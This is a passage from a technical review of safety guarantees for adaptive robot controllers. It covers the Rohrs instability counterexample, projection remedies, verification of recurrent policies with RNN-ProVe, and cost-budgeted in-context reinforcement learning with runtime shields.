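By about 1980, several adaptive controllers had proofs of this kind. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) showed that the proofs required the designer to know how many stages of delay lie between a command and its effect. Real machines never meet this assumption because they always have fast dynamics that the model leaves out, such as a motor's lag or a flexing arm.

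Their simulated plant was meant to behave like a simple first-order system that responds in about one second. They added a well-damped second-order lag about 15 times faster, which an engineer might reasonably ignore. They tested several inputs:

- With a command that oscillated at 16.1 radians per second, the controller's two coefficients grew steadily until the system became violently unstable. At that frequency the plant's response lagged by half a cycle, so corrections reinforced the error.
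- With a similar command at 8 radians per second, the system remained stable.
- With a constant command and a small disturbance at 8 radians per second, the output seemed to settle. But one coefficient kept drifting, and the system eventually became unstable.
- With a command of zero and a constant disturbance, the same thing happened after a longer wait.

The one-coefficient example shows the same slow drift when a constant push p is added, so that dx/dt = x + u + p. The speed no longer reaches zero, and because dθ/dt = −γ·x² is always negative, θ keeps falling. In the ideal model this is harmless, since a lower θ only makes the correction stronger. But if the command passes through two motor lags of 0.1 seconds each, the standard stability test gives a limit of about θ = −16, below which the drone oscillates with growing swings. The drift takes about 20 minutes to reach that limit with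 p = 1 and about 32 hours with p = 0.1, because the time is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance, as Rohrs and colleagues also found. A half-hour test flight with the smaller push would therefore not reveal the instability.

The 1983 report concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence. In the journal version, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) allowed their use where a backup controller or another "safety net" could guarantee stability. In a commentary printed with it, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström blamed the inputs more than the algorithms. A constant command can determine only one coefficient, but the controller was adjusting two, so they could drift together without any visible effect. Åström recommended either using a command with enough slow variation to determine both or switching adaptation off when the data are uninformative.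 Rohrs and colleagues agreed that variation helps but cautioned that it may protect against only an extremely small amount of modeling error. A delivery drone would also have to vary its motion deliberately to provide that variation.

### Projection and other remedies

According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, the remedies that followed relied either on sufficiently varied commands or on changes to the update rule. One such change is projection, in which the engineer chooses an interval sure to contain the correct coefficient, and the controller discards any update that would move its coefficient outside that interval.

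In the example, suppose the engineer knows only that a lies between −2 and 2. The correct θ* then lies between −4 and 0, so −5 to 0 is a safe interval. The rule stops θ from falling below −5, so the drift ends well short of −16. With p = 1, the speed settles at 0.25.

Projection also preserves the Lyapunov proof. At the edge of the interval, θ* lies on the inner side, so an outward step would increase the coefficient's part of V. Discarding that step can only lower dV/dt. Lavretsky, Gibson and Annaswamy (2011), in *Projection Operator in Adaptive Systems*, prove this for any number of coefficients and any convex region (one without dents or holes). Their version gradually slows the outward part of the update near the edge and does not change movement along the edge. The coefficients stay inside the region whatever the rest of the system does. Clipping the terrain estimate in Rapid Motor Adaptation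 would confine it just as strictly, but that system has no Lyapunov proof to preserve.

Hussain and colleagues applied projection to the system in the Rohrs counterexample. They proved that with a limit of 16.7 on the coefficient, every signal remains bounded from any starting state and for any bounded command. In simulation, the command that had originally destabilized the system no longer did, and removing the limit brought the instability back. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, extended the approach to linear systems with many state variables, provided sensors can measure all of them.

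A bounded system can still behave badly. With a constant command of 10, Hussain and colleagues' simulated system fell into a limit cycle, in which the coefficient repeatedly reached and left the edge of its interval. The bound is also very loose. With their published constants and an adaptation speed of 1, their formula gives an error bound in the billions, while in one of their simulations the error stayed below 1. The proof rules out unlimited growth, but an engineer could not use the bound to decide how far to keep a drone from a wall.

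Neural-Fly uses the pull toward zero, −λâ, instead of projection. In the one-coefficient example with p = 1, a pull of λ = 0.01 stops the drift at about −5.3. But when there is no disturbance, the pull keeps moving the learned coefficient toward zero, so x ends at 0.1 instead of zero. This error corresponds to the λ‖a‖ term in Neural-Fly's bound.

### Premises of Neural-Fly's own proof

Neural-Fly's theorem assumes that the drone produces the commanded force instantly. On the real drone, computation and communication took 15 to 30 milliseconds, and a standard autopilot then had to tilt the drone before the force pointed the right way. An engineer could count the resulting discrepancy as part of d, but its size depends on how sharply the controller maneuvers, so bounding it requires analyzing the whole loop, including the delays. The flights suggest the discrepancy was tolerable at the gains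 the researchers chose. The theorem doesn't include a limit on the adaptation gains, but the researchers found one in practice by raising the gains until the drone overshot or became jittery.

The theorem also omits the motors' limits. The drone could produce thrust of 2.2 times its weight, while u in the theorem can be as large as the formula requires. O'Connell and colleagues say that flight near those limits needs further research. Such limits also mattered on the X-15-3, whose tail surfaces could not move as fast as its controller commanded. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) describes simulations in which enforcing such limits made an adaptive system unstable unless the update rule also accounted for them. More generally, *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) explains that guarantees no longer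 hold from every starting condition because of unmodeled dynamics and limits on the controls.

Software can also violate the proof's premises. The proof treats time as continuous and requires P to remain positive definite, which roughly means that every gain stays above zero. In a first implementation that used simple discrete steps, P sometimes lost this property, so Neural-Fly uses a two-step update modeled on the Kalman filter, a standard estimator that avoids the problem. A verifier therefore has to check the code as well as the theorem.

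### Bounded error and safe flight

Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem bounds only the drone's distance from its planned path. If that path runs through a tree, a drone that follows it perfectly will crash. The bound does not cover obstacles, people, battery charge or whether the mission still makes sense.

How much error is safe also depends on where the drone flies, so the same controller with the same theorem could be safe in an open field and unsafe at a gate. In another experiment, the drone, which is 85 centimeters wide, flew through gates 110 centimeters wide in wind of about 3 meters per second. If centered, it had 12.5 centimeters to spare on each side. In wind of 12.1 meters per second, its average error on the figure eight was 8.7 centimeters, and at some moments the error must have been larger.

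Finally, the bound covers the error that remains after convergence, but the drone can collide with something before then. In the one-coefficient example, the proof still holds when γ is lowered from 1 to 0.1, but the speed peaks at 3.3 instead of 1.41 before it dies out. O'Connell and colleagues' full proof also limits the error during convergence, and that limit depends on how wrong the initial estimate is. To use it, an operator would need to know the worst sudden change in wind the drone could meet. A safety case would have to combine such a limit with a planner that keeps the drone at least that far from every obstacle.

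### Proofs for larger networks

Recent work extends these proofs to controllers that change more than a final layer of coefficients. *LyLA-Therm* (2025) uses a Lyapunov function to derive an update rule for a deep network's weights, and adds randomness to the updates to encourage exploration. *Lyapunov-based Adaptive Transformer (LyAT) for Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2025) derives such a rule for a transformer and tests it on a quadrotor. Neither needs Neural-Fly's 12 minutes of training data, because the network learns entirely in use. Both allow for random effects, so they guarantee only that the error stays within a bounded region with some probability.

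The transformer-controlled drone flew a figure eight with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 21.75 centimeters. Neural-Fly's errors ranged from 3.2 to 9.4 centimeters, but the drones and conditions differed, so these results do not establish which method is better. The transformer-controlled flight shows that a real drone can fly stably without pretraining.

*Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) returns to the problem that Rohrs and colleagues raised. It proves stability for a broad class of nonlinear systems as long as the unmodeled part stays below a threshold, δ₀. A larger neural network can describe the system more accurately, which shrinks the unmodeled part, but it can also react more sharply to small changes in its input, which lowers δ₀. Adding neurons may therefore invalidate the stability guarantee even if it improves the predictions.

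*Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (2025) adds a neural network to a conventional stabilizing controller and structures the combination so that the tracking error stays bounded whatever parameters the network learns. Engineers can then train the network without rechecking stability after each change.

Neural-Fly's equations of motion also describe robot arms, and its update rule builds on one published for arms in 1989. The theorem is harder to apply to walking robots, because its equations have no term for the impact of each footfall.

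## RNN-ProVe: estimating how often a policy with memory misbehaves

Neural-Fly has an error bound because its designers chose an update rule they could analyze. In a recurrent network, training determines what the memory holds and how each observation changes it, so the designers don't choose such a rule. Marzari and Marchesini developed RNN-ProVe for policies that use these networks. It estimates what share of a policy's possible memory states lead to a forbidden action, rather than trying to prove that the policy never misbehaves.

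### Checking a network on a set of inputs

The survey by Marzari and colleagues shows how an engineer can express the rule "with an obstacle straight ahead, never drive forward" for a memoryless robot with a laser range finder. The network scores three actions (forward, left and right), and the robot takes the one with the highest score. The engineer puts an interval around each sensor reading to allow for noise, and these intervals form a box of inputs. The rule holds if, at every point in the box, left or right scores higher than forward.

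The simplest tools carry the intervals through the network layer by layer, up to the action scores. For example, if two readings each lie between 0 and 1, the output of a unit that computes their difference must lie between −1 and 1. If the final intervals are too wide to settle the question, these tools cut the box in half and check each half separately. With repeated cuts, the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

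*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) proposes counting violations, because a yes-or-no verdict does not show how common they are. The procedure first uses a verifier to check whether any input in the box violates the property. If none does, the whole box is safe. It then checks whether any input satisfies the property, and if none does, the whole box is unsafe. Otherwise it splits the box and repeats both checks on each part. In the paper's example, a toy network has two inputs between 0 and 1 and should never produce a negative output. At a resolution of two decimal places, 8,951 of the 10,201 possible input pairs break this rule, a violation rate of 87.7%.

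### What a memory adds

For a recurrent policy, a verifier also has to know which memory states can accompany a given observation.

Unrolling avoids this by checking one copy of the network per time step. It adds (t − 1)·n nodes for a network with n memory units over t steps (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020, *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*). Eight units over 180 steps add 1,432 nodes, and an exact verifier's running time can grow exponentially with the number of nodes. On one small network, a tool based on unrolling had not finished a 180-step check after 24 hours.

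Jacoby and colleagues replaced the copies with an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and remains true after every step. Suppose a memory unit m starts at zero, adds an input of at most 3 at each step, and returns to zero whenever the sum is negative. Then before step t,

m(t) ≤ 3(t − 1).

This holds at t = 1, when m is zero, and it continues to hold at each later step because m can grow by at most 3 per step. The verifier can use this inequality in place of the whole history. With invariants, the 180-step check took 2.5 seconds. The method also proved 67% of 2,850 properties of six larger speaker-recognition networks, but was inconclusive on the rest. It succeeded less often on longer sequences because the bounds kept widening while the actual memory values typically grew much less.

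Bounding each memory unit separately can also cause false alarms. Suppose a robot's memory has two units, where A stores its latest leftward speed, B stores its latest rightward speed, and the unused unit is zero. If speeds go up to 3, each unit lies between 0 and 3, so the tool checks the whole square of combinations, including A = 3 with B = 3. But the robot cannot move left and right at once, so the feasible states lie on only two edges of the square. A policy that misbehaves only when both units are large is therefore safe, but the tool still reports a violation.

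Intervals can even widen while the memory shrinks. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives an example with a memory of two numbers. At each step the pair rotates by 45 degrees and shrinks by about 15%. Interval arithmetic must enclose the rotated square in a new upright one, which is 20% wider than the last. After ten steps without new input, the memory has shrunk to 19% of its original size, but the intervals have grown sixfold.

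They found a similar effect in trained text classifiers built from GRUs and LSTMs, two common recurrent designs. They perturbed the numbers representing a single word and measured the largest perturbation they could prove harmless using the intervals. For a word 16 steps back, it was about a ten-thousandth of the size for the most recent word, and from 128 steps back they could prove nothing. Some newer designs, such as Mamba and minGRU, avoid this compounding because each memory number fades at a rate that depends on the input but not on the memory, so carrying the intervals from step to step adds no further error. A designer can therefore make a policy easier to verify by choosing one of these designs, although their intervals were still very loose for other reasons.

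More precise methods need more computation. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) computes the exact set of states that a recurrent controller can reach when a second recurrent network models the machine. Each unit that might be either on or off adds a yes-or-no variable at every time step, and the paper's example has only 10 hidden units. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) limits the computation by splitting intervals only at the time steps that matter most for the property.

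### Learning which memory states are feasible

RNN-ProVe replaces the intervals with a learned test of feasibility. Marzari and Marchesini tried it mainly on a navigation task, in which an agent crosses a grid from one corner to the opposite one. Obstacles fill about a fifth of the cells, and the agent sees only the cells next to it, so it needs its memory to work out where it is. The method has four steps:

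1. During the policy's training, the program records each memory state together with the true state of the world, such as the agent's position.
2. A second network, the classifier, learns from these records to judge whether a memory state is feasible in a given state of the world.
3. For a position the engineer wants to check, the program draws random memory states from the full box and keeps those the classifier accepts.
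4. The program runs the policy on each accepted memory state, together with the observation from that position, and counts how often the policy chooses a forbidden action.

The reported violation rate is the number of violations divided by the number of accepted memory states.

The guarantee allows for errors in both the classifier and the sampling. The total error is ê + ε_clf + ε_ver. Here ê is the classifier's error rate on held-out examples, ε_clf is the uncertainty in that rate, and ε_ver is the sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent samples, gives the number of samples needed to keep an error below ε except with probability δ:

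N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.02 and a failure probability of 0.0005, the method needs ln(4,000)/0.0008, or about 10,368, accepted memory states. The classifier needs the same number of held-out examples. If it misjudges 1% of them, the total error is 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.05, so the estimated violation rate is within five percentage points of the true rate with 99.9% confidence.

The number of samples needed does not depend on how many memory units the policy has or how long its history is, which is the method's main advantage over exact checking. However, reducing the permitted error by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many samples. More sampling also does not reduce ê, so the classifier's accuracy limits how rare a violation the method can measure.

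### Results on three grids

The table gives averages over ten trained policies per grid. Each estimate uses a million randomly sampled memory states. The exact check uses the same classifier but calculates the violation rate without sampling. The margins are in percentage points, at 99% confidence.

| Grid | Memory units | RNN-ProVe | No feasibility test | Exact check | Time for exact check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
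| 4×4 | 4 | 1.42% ± 1.00 | 23.87% | 1.43% | 216 seconds |
| 8×8 | 8 | 13.37% ± 1.05 | 21.24% | 13.01% | 1,051 seconds |
| 16×16 | 12 | 0.79% ± 2.61 | 4.94% | No result | Stopped after 45 minutes |

RNN-ProVe took less than 0.03 seconds per estimate, presumably not counting the time to train the classifier. Its estimates closely match the results of the exact check on the two smaller grids. Without the feasibility test, the estimated violation rate on the smallest grid is almost 17 times as high, because most random memory states could never arise in use.

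The exact check uses the same classifier as RNN-ProVe, so their agreement confirms the sampling but not the classifier's accuracy in identifying feasible states. The researchers could determine the feasible states exactly only on the 4×4 grid, where the violation rate was 1.44%, almost the same as with the classifier.

The 2.61-point margin for the largest grid may be too narrow. The theorem measures violations as a share of the whole box of memory states, while the reported rate is a share of only the states the classifier accepted. On this grid, the classifier accepted about one in eight random states and misjudged 1.64% of the held-out examples. If it also wrongly accepted 1.64% of the random states, those would make up about 13% of the accepted states, enough to shift the violation rate by more than the margin.

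RNN-ProVe gives a memory state that occurs once in a million runs the same weight as one that occurs on every run, so its 13% figure for the 8×8 grid is not the share of runs on which the agent crashes. An engineer who wants to know how often the agent crashes in normal use still has to run it many times and count. RNN-ProVe is better suited to finding positions where the policy needs a favorable history to behave safely. Its map of the 8×8 grid showed violations concentrated at particular positions near obstacles, a pattern not visible in the policies' good average scores.

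Marzari and Marchesini also tested pairs of agents that have to push a box together. They counted failing to push when in position as a violation. The violation rate was 1.2% with 16 memory units per agent and 1.7% with 32. They had no exact check for these rates.

All these networks are tiny. The navigation policies have 4 to 12 memory units, whereas LocoFormer stores results from 255 time steps in every layer. The tasks also have a finite number of positions, observations and actions. To use RNN-ProVe on a walking robot, engineers would first have to divide continuous sensor readings into a finite set of values or find another way to identify feasible memory states.

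### The hardness theorem

Marzari and Marchesini prove that calculating the exact violation rate is #P-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every counting problem in the class #P, such as counting the variable settings that make a logical formula true.

The theorem extends a known hardness result to recurrent policies, but its proof does not show that adaptive policies are harder to verify than memoryless ones. The proof considers a recurrent policy for a single time step, with the observation fixed and the memory state as the only input. Over one step, such a policy is equivalent to a memoryless network that takes the memory state as its input. In their 2023 paper, Marzari and colleagues had already proved that counting violations is #P-hard for memoryless networks. Even finding a single violation is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known for that either.

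Exact counting is slow in practice for memoryless networks too. In a benchmark from the survey by Marzari and colleagues, mapping every unsafe input of a network for aircraft collision avoidance took 6,352 seconds, almost two hours. A sampling method found about 90% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds.

Memory does add the problem of finding the feasible histories. For a memoryless policy, an engineer can often take the range of inputs from the sensor's data sheet. The feasible memory states depend on the policy's weights and on every possible interaction between the policy and its surroundings, so they change whenever someone retrains the policy. Unrolling also takes more work as the history gets longer, whereas checking one decision of a memoryless policy takes the same work however long the policy has been running.

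### Histories that training never produced

RNN-ProVe learns from training which memory states are feasible, so its estimate does not cover faults that did not occur in training. Suppose a robot has trained only with healthy legs and a knee locks. The joint readings would follow a pattern absent from training and might put the memory into states unlike any the classifier has learned from. If the classifier rejects those states as infeasible, RNN-ProVe does not count them. A policy that misbehaves in 1% of the familiar memory states and 40% of those caused by the locked knee would then have a reported rate of about 1%. The held-out examples would not reveal the problem if they came from the same training. Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that their certificates depend on how well training covers the feasible histories.

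This is a serious gap for adaptation, because engineers use adaptive policies largely to cope with conditions they did not foresee. On the 4×4 grid, the policy's good behavior clearly did not extend to memory states outside its experience. The classifier accepted about 13% of the random memory states, so the table's rates with and without the feasibility test imply that roughly 27% of the rejected states led to a violation, compared with 1.4% of the accepted ones. Most of the rejected states could never occur, though, and a real fault might produce less extreme ones.

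Engineers could narrow the gap by including more kinds of damage in training. They might also use the classifier as an alarm that slows or stops a robot when its memory state looks infeasible and the estimate no longer applies. Marzari and Marchesini did not test this, and their classifier would need changes because it relies on the true state of the world, which a robot usually cannot observe in full.

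### Controllers with stability built in

Another approach restricts the recurrent network during training so that a proof covers every history it can meet with a specified machine. Gu, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems*, begin with ordinary reinforcement learning. After each update, their program moves the weights to a nearby point in a set where it can construct a Lyapunov function for the machine and the memory together. The resulting guarantee is

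‖x(k)‖ ≤ c · ρ^k · ‖x(0)‖,

where x(k) is the machine's deviation from its target state after k steps, c is a constant that comes from the Lyapunov function, and ρ is normally below 1. With c = 10 and ρ = 0.95, the deviation could at first grow to almost ten times its starting size, but after 45 steps it must be smaller than at the start.

This method needs a model of the machine, but no classifier for feasible memory states. The basic version requires exact linear equations of motion. An extended version allows part of the model to be uncertain, as long as the engineer can state a mathematical limit on how that part behaves. The guarantee holds for a weakened motor if the limit covers it, even if training never included it, but no longer applies if a leg breaks and the robot's motion goes beyond the limit.

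Gu and colleagues compared their method with ordinary reinforcement learning on six simulated tasks, including balancing a pendulum, steering a car and stabilizing the frequency of a power grid. Their controllers brought the system to its target in every task. Ordinary controllers failed from some starting points in every task except steering, where the car is stable without any control. The method's extra training step becomes slow for large networks. The number of quantities to solve for grows with the square of the network's size, and solving time typically grows with the cube of that number, so the step takes about 64 times as long when the network doubles in size. The method adds no computation when the controller is in use.

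The stability guarantee, like Neural-Fly's error bound, does not cover obstacles. RNN-ProVe can check for a forbidden action such as moving into an obstacle, so it could complement the stability guarantee in a small, well-modeled system.

*React to Surprises* (2025) avoids the computationally demanding step by using a type of recurrent network that is contracting for any parameter values. If two copies of a contracting network start with different memories but receive the same inputs, their memories converge, so the effects of past events fade. Engineers can train these networks with ordinary methods.

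Fading memory can also erase information that a model needs. Xie and Alanwar trained some text classifiers with a cap on how long each number in their memory could last, which helped them prove results for texts of unlimited length. After 4,096 further words, the capped models for which these proofs held had no detectable trace of the review they had to classify. In a separate test that required memory, only a cap of twice the necessary memory span preserved both the proofs and most of the performance. A robot's designers would likewise have to weigh easier proofs against a memory long enough to remember a fault.

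## Safe in-context reinforcement learning: adapting within a cost budget

RNN-ProVe estimates how often a policy with memory takes a forbidden action, which ideally is never. Some agents cannot meet that standard because they discover hazards only by running into them. For these agents, researchers have begun to set a cost budget, which limits the counted harm, such as collisions, that an agent may cause in each episode while it learns.

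These agents use in-context reinforcement learning: with frozen weights, they improve as their context fills with earlier attempts and the rewards those attempts earned.

### Two ways to train such an agent

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer to imitate the process of learning. They ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many separate tasks and saved its full learning history on each. They then trained the transformer to predict every action in those histories from what came before it. The recorded actions gradually improve over several episodes, so a transformer that predicts them well has to continue the improvement.

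One test was Dark Room, a grid of 9 by 9 cells with a hidden goal. The agent observes only its own position and has 20 steps per episode. The trained network found goals by trial and error, then returned to them, and needed less experience than the algorithm it had copied. It needed a context of two to four episodes to learn nearly optimally. A network that had copied only fully trained experts failed to explore in most of the tests.

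The other route is to train directly over many tasks. Researchers train a network with memory to maximize its total reward over several episodes, and rely on that training to produce a good exploration strategy. LocoFormer was trained this way, with repeated trials on the same robot. Laskin and colleagues compared algorithm distillation with RL², an established direct method. Distillation matched RL²'s final performance in the dark rooms and came within 13% of it in a three-dimensional maze.

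The training method affects safety. A distilled agent can learn caution only from the histories it copies, while direct training lets the designer penalize harm as it happens in the simulator.

### SCARED: one penalty for all episodes

Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, define the problem that a safe agent of this kind has to solve. Let G(k) be the total reward in episode k, C(k) the total cost and δ the budget. Over K episodes on a new task, the agent should

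maximize E[ G(1) + … + G(K) ], subject to E[ C(k) ] ≤ δ for every k.

The limit applies to every episode, including the first, when the agent knows least. A budget of zero would often be unrealistic. For example, one of the test grids has 25 hidden obstacles in 81 cells. If the obstacles were spread evenly, a route through six unfamiliar cells would hit almost two on average.

Their method, SCARED, uses direct training. The standard way to enforce such a limit is to subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to the overspending times a multiplier λ, and to raise λ for as long as the agent overspends. With a separate multiplier for each episode, the researchers would have to fix the number of episodes in advance. Later multipliers would also get fewer updates, which made training unstable. SCARED therefore uses a single λ and penalizes only the episodes that exceed the budget:

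L = E[ G(1) + … + G(K) ] − λ · [ sum over k of max(0, E[C(k)] − δ) ].

After each round of training, λ changes in proportion to the overspending in the worst episode, but never falls below zero.

Suppose the budget is 5 and the expected costs in three episodes are 9, 4 and 2. SCARED's penalty is 4λ, because only the first episode exceeds the budget, and λ keeps rising until that episode's expected cost is no more than 5. A penalty on the plain sum of the differences from the budget would be zero (4 − 1 − 3 = 0), because the two episodes under budget would offset the one over it.

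The policy also receives the remaining budget as an input. This input starts at δ, and the program subtracts each cost as it occurs. For example, if an agent has a budget of 10 and hits two obstacles at a cost of 1 each, the input drops to 8. Training uses many budgets, so an operator can choose one later without retraining the policy.

Moeini and colleagues prove that the fixed points of this procedure are exactly the solutions of the constrained problem. At a fixed point, the policy is the best possible for the current λ, and λ has stopped changing. They assume that expected rewards and costs are bounded and change continuously with the policy, that at least one optimal policy meets the budget, and that the penalized and constrained problems have the same optimal value (zero duality gap).

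The theorem does not show that training ever reaches a fixed point, and the paper leaves that question open. Training can measure costs only on the training tasks, so experiments are needed to test whether the agent keeps to its budget on a new task.

### From obstacles near the center to obstacles near the edge

Many earlier tests placed training and test goals at random over the same map, so an agent could handle a new goal by combining what it had learned about nearby goals. Moeini and colleagues designed a harder test, in which the agent starts at the center of the map and the chance that a cell at distance d from the center holds an obstacle is proportional to e^(−αd) in training and e^(αd) in testing. Goals follow the same rule, so cells near the center are the most likely to hold a goal or an obstacle in training and the least likely in testing.

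With their setting of α = 0.5, a cell one step from the center gets about 4.5 times as much weight as a cell four steps away in training, and the ratio is reversed in testing. The researchers prove that the two distributions separate completely as α approaches infinity. At 0.5 the distributions still overlap, since any cell can hold an obstacle in either phase. The test is harder than the earlier ones, but it mainly changes how likely each cell is to hold an obstacle.

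They used this design for the grid and for two simulated robots, Point and Car, that cannot sense obstacles from a distance. Two other tasks used simulated running robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, with speed limits that differed from those in training but came from the same range. In all five environments, SCARED's reward rose and its cost fell from episode to episode. It earned more reward when given a larger budget. The cost of its worst episode closely followed the requested budget, and nearly all episodes stayed within that budget.

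The main baseline was Safe AD, which applies algorithm distillation to the histories of a safe reinforcement learning algorithm. It did fairly well on the grid. With the Point and Car robots, its reward improved but its cost did not fall. With Ant, its cost rose and its reward fell as the context grew, although its weights never changed. An engineer who approved it after one or two episodes would have missed this decline. Longer context windows generally made Safe AD worse but helped SCARED.

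Two other baselines updated their weights on each new task, and neither learned to stay safe. One of them, SafeMeta, earned high rewards with the running robots but did not reduce its violations.

### Average cost and a single deployment

An operator who buys one robot cannot rely on a limit on expected cost. Take a budget of five collisions. A policy that has no collisions in 95% of its episodes and 100 in the other 5% has an expected cost of exactly 5, so it meets the limit. For costs that are never negative, all that follows from the limit is Markov's inequality:

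Pr[ C ≥ c ] ≤ δ / c.

With δ = 5, up to one episode in ten could still have 50 collisions or more.

The experiments also average over tasks, while a deployed robot usually stays with one. Suppose a robot has two collisions per episode in each of 99 buildings and 200 in the hundredth. The average is 3.98, within the budget of 5, but the last building has 200 collisions in every episode. The budget resets each episode, so a robot that uses all of it in each of 50 episodes has 250 collisions. The robot's building may also be unlike any in the tests.

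The cost signal also has to measure the right things. Moeini and colleagues warn that their method does not remove risk where there are unmodeled hazards or people who try to cause harm. They recommend human oversight and additional safety mechanisms.

### Distilling a more careful teacher

In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) later returned to the weak baseline and changed the histories it learns from. They wrote a teacher program that explores more when more of the budget remains. After its first reward or first cost, depending on the task, it switches to an expert policy that exploits what the search has found. They also gave the teacher a different budget for each history, to show the agent how behavior should change when little budget is left. In the grid world, agents trained on histories with a single fixed budget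 finished with lower rewards and had about 0.8 more collisions per episode.

Their second change, called A-Lag, makes a correction during use. An extra part of the network predicts the immediate cost of each action, and the program lowers the probability of costly actions:

new probability of a ∝ old probability of a · exp(−λ · predicted cost of a).

After each episode, it updates the multiplier:

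λ(k+1) = λ(k) + η · [C(k) − δ] / B_max,

where B_max is the largest budget in training and λ stays between zero and a preset maximum, λ_max. The researchers set η equal to λ_max. If B_max is 10, an episode that costs 8 against a budget of 5 therefore raises λ by 30% of its maximum. The agent now has two kinds of memory, its context and this one number. An operator can read the number and reset it.

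A-Lag had a lower average cost than Safe AD trained on the same histories in all five environments, though only slightly lower in two. Its final reward was also lower in four of the environments, by 18% with Ant and by 5% to 7% in the other three. Kwon and colleagues also counted how often each agent exceeded its budget and by how much, which earlier work on safe in-context learning had not reported.

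| Robot and agent | Episodes over budget | Average overspending in those episodes |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, Safe AD | 12.3% | about 20 |
| HalfCheetah, A-Lag | 15.8% | about 13 |
| Ant, Safe AD | 35.6% | about 6 |
| Ant, A-Lag | 18.4% | about 12 |

With HalfCheetah, A-Lag had the lower average cost but exceeded its budget more often. With Ant, it exceeded the budget about half as often, but by twice as much each time. To choose between the agents, an operator would need to know both how often each one exceeds its budget and by how much, because the average cost shows neither.

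The better teacher did not fully fix Safe AD's earlier problem. On Ant, the share of Safe AD's episodes that went over budget dropped after the first episode but rose again as the context grew, while A-Lag's share stayed low.

Kwon and colleagues prove that for a fixed history, raising λ never raises the expected predicted cost of the next action. They stress that this does not guarantee that the agent meets its budget, because different actions lead to different histories and the prediction covers only one step. On Ant, for example, using the multiplier λ instead of holding it at zero reduced the share of episodes over budget from 21.0% to 18.4% but raised the average cost.

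### Runtime filters: checking each action against a prediction

A-Lag raises its penalty only after an episode has gone wrong. A runtime filter, also called a shield, checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces any that fail. The filter leaves the policy free to change, whereas SafeAdapt restricts the policy itself by confining weight updates to a certified region.

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, built a filter that adapts together with the policy. It is meant for robots whose mass, friction, damping, inertia or gravity may differ from one episode to the next. The filter predicts the next state as a weighted sum,

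predicted next state = b₁·g₁(s, a) + … + b_k·g_k(s, a),

where s is the current state and a the proposed action. The functions g are neural networks with frozen weights. The program fits the coefficients b to recent motion by least squares, much as Neural-Fly adjusts a few coefficients on top of a frozen network. The coefficients also go to the policy as inputs.

The filter works in stages:

1. If the robot is far enough from every hazard that no single action could reach one, the policy's action goes ahead unchecked.
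2. Otherwise, the program draws several candidate actions from the policy and predicts the next state for each.
3. It computes the safety margin in each predicted state, for example the distance to the nearest obstacle, and subtracts an allowance for prediction error.
4. It picks at random among the highest-scoring actions with a positive result. If there are none, it takes the action with the best score.

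The allowance comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to bound the next one. For a failure rate of 2% and 99 past errors, the basic version uses the 98th smallest error as the bound. The filter uses an adaptive version that adjusts the bound as conditions change. If the bound is 0.03 meters and the filter subtracts it twice, once for the robot's position and once for the obstacle's, an action with a predicted clearance of 0.10 meters passes with a margin of 0.04 meters. If recent predictions have been worse and the bound is 0.06 meters, the same action fails.

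Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most

δ + ε(1 − δ),

where δ is now the failure rate of the error bound, and ε accounts for steps on which the filter does not find a safe action. With δ = 2% and ε = 5%, the limit is 6.9%. The theorem assumes that the error bound really does hold 98% of the time. It also gives no value for ε, and if ε is 1 the limit is 100% and rules out nothing. Even in the best case, with ε = 0, a run of 1,000 steps could contain 20 unsafe ones on average.

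The researchers tested the filter in simulation with two robots and four tasks, using physical quantities outside the training range and more obstacles than in training. Combined with a training objective that discourages costly actions, the filter consistently gave a good balance of high reward and few violations. Two of the rival methods also kept violations low but gave up much of the reward. The filter alone also did well, but less consistently. The full check ran on 7% to 29% of steps, depending on the task, and increased computing time per episode by 5% to 45%.

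The paper describes "false confidence" as the main risk, meaning that people may trust the probabilities in conditions that the training data hardly covered. Kwon and colleagues recommend that developers report how often the filter intervenes and when it fails.

### Q-Barrier: checking against the remaining budget

A one-step check cannot tell whether an action will prove expensive later. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, added a filter to SCARED that looks at the rest of the episode. An encoder summarizes the context, and several networks use the summary to predict the total future cost of each action. The filter takes the highest of these predictions, Q(a), and compares it with the remaining budget B:

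margin(a) = B − Q(a).

The filter leaves an action's weight unchanged if its margin is positive and multiplies the weight by exp(margin) if it is negative, so the weight shrinks as the predicted overspending grows. Suppose B is 2 and the policy assigns three actions probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%. If their predicted costs are 1, 3 and 5, their new probabilities after normalization are about 60%, 33% and 7%. The most dangerous action is now unlikely but still possible. For robots with continuous actions, the filter draws eight candidates from the policy and weights those.

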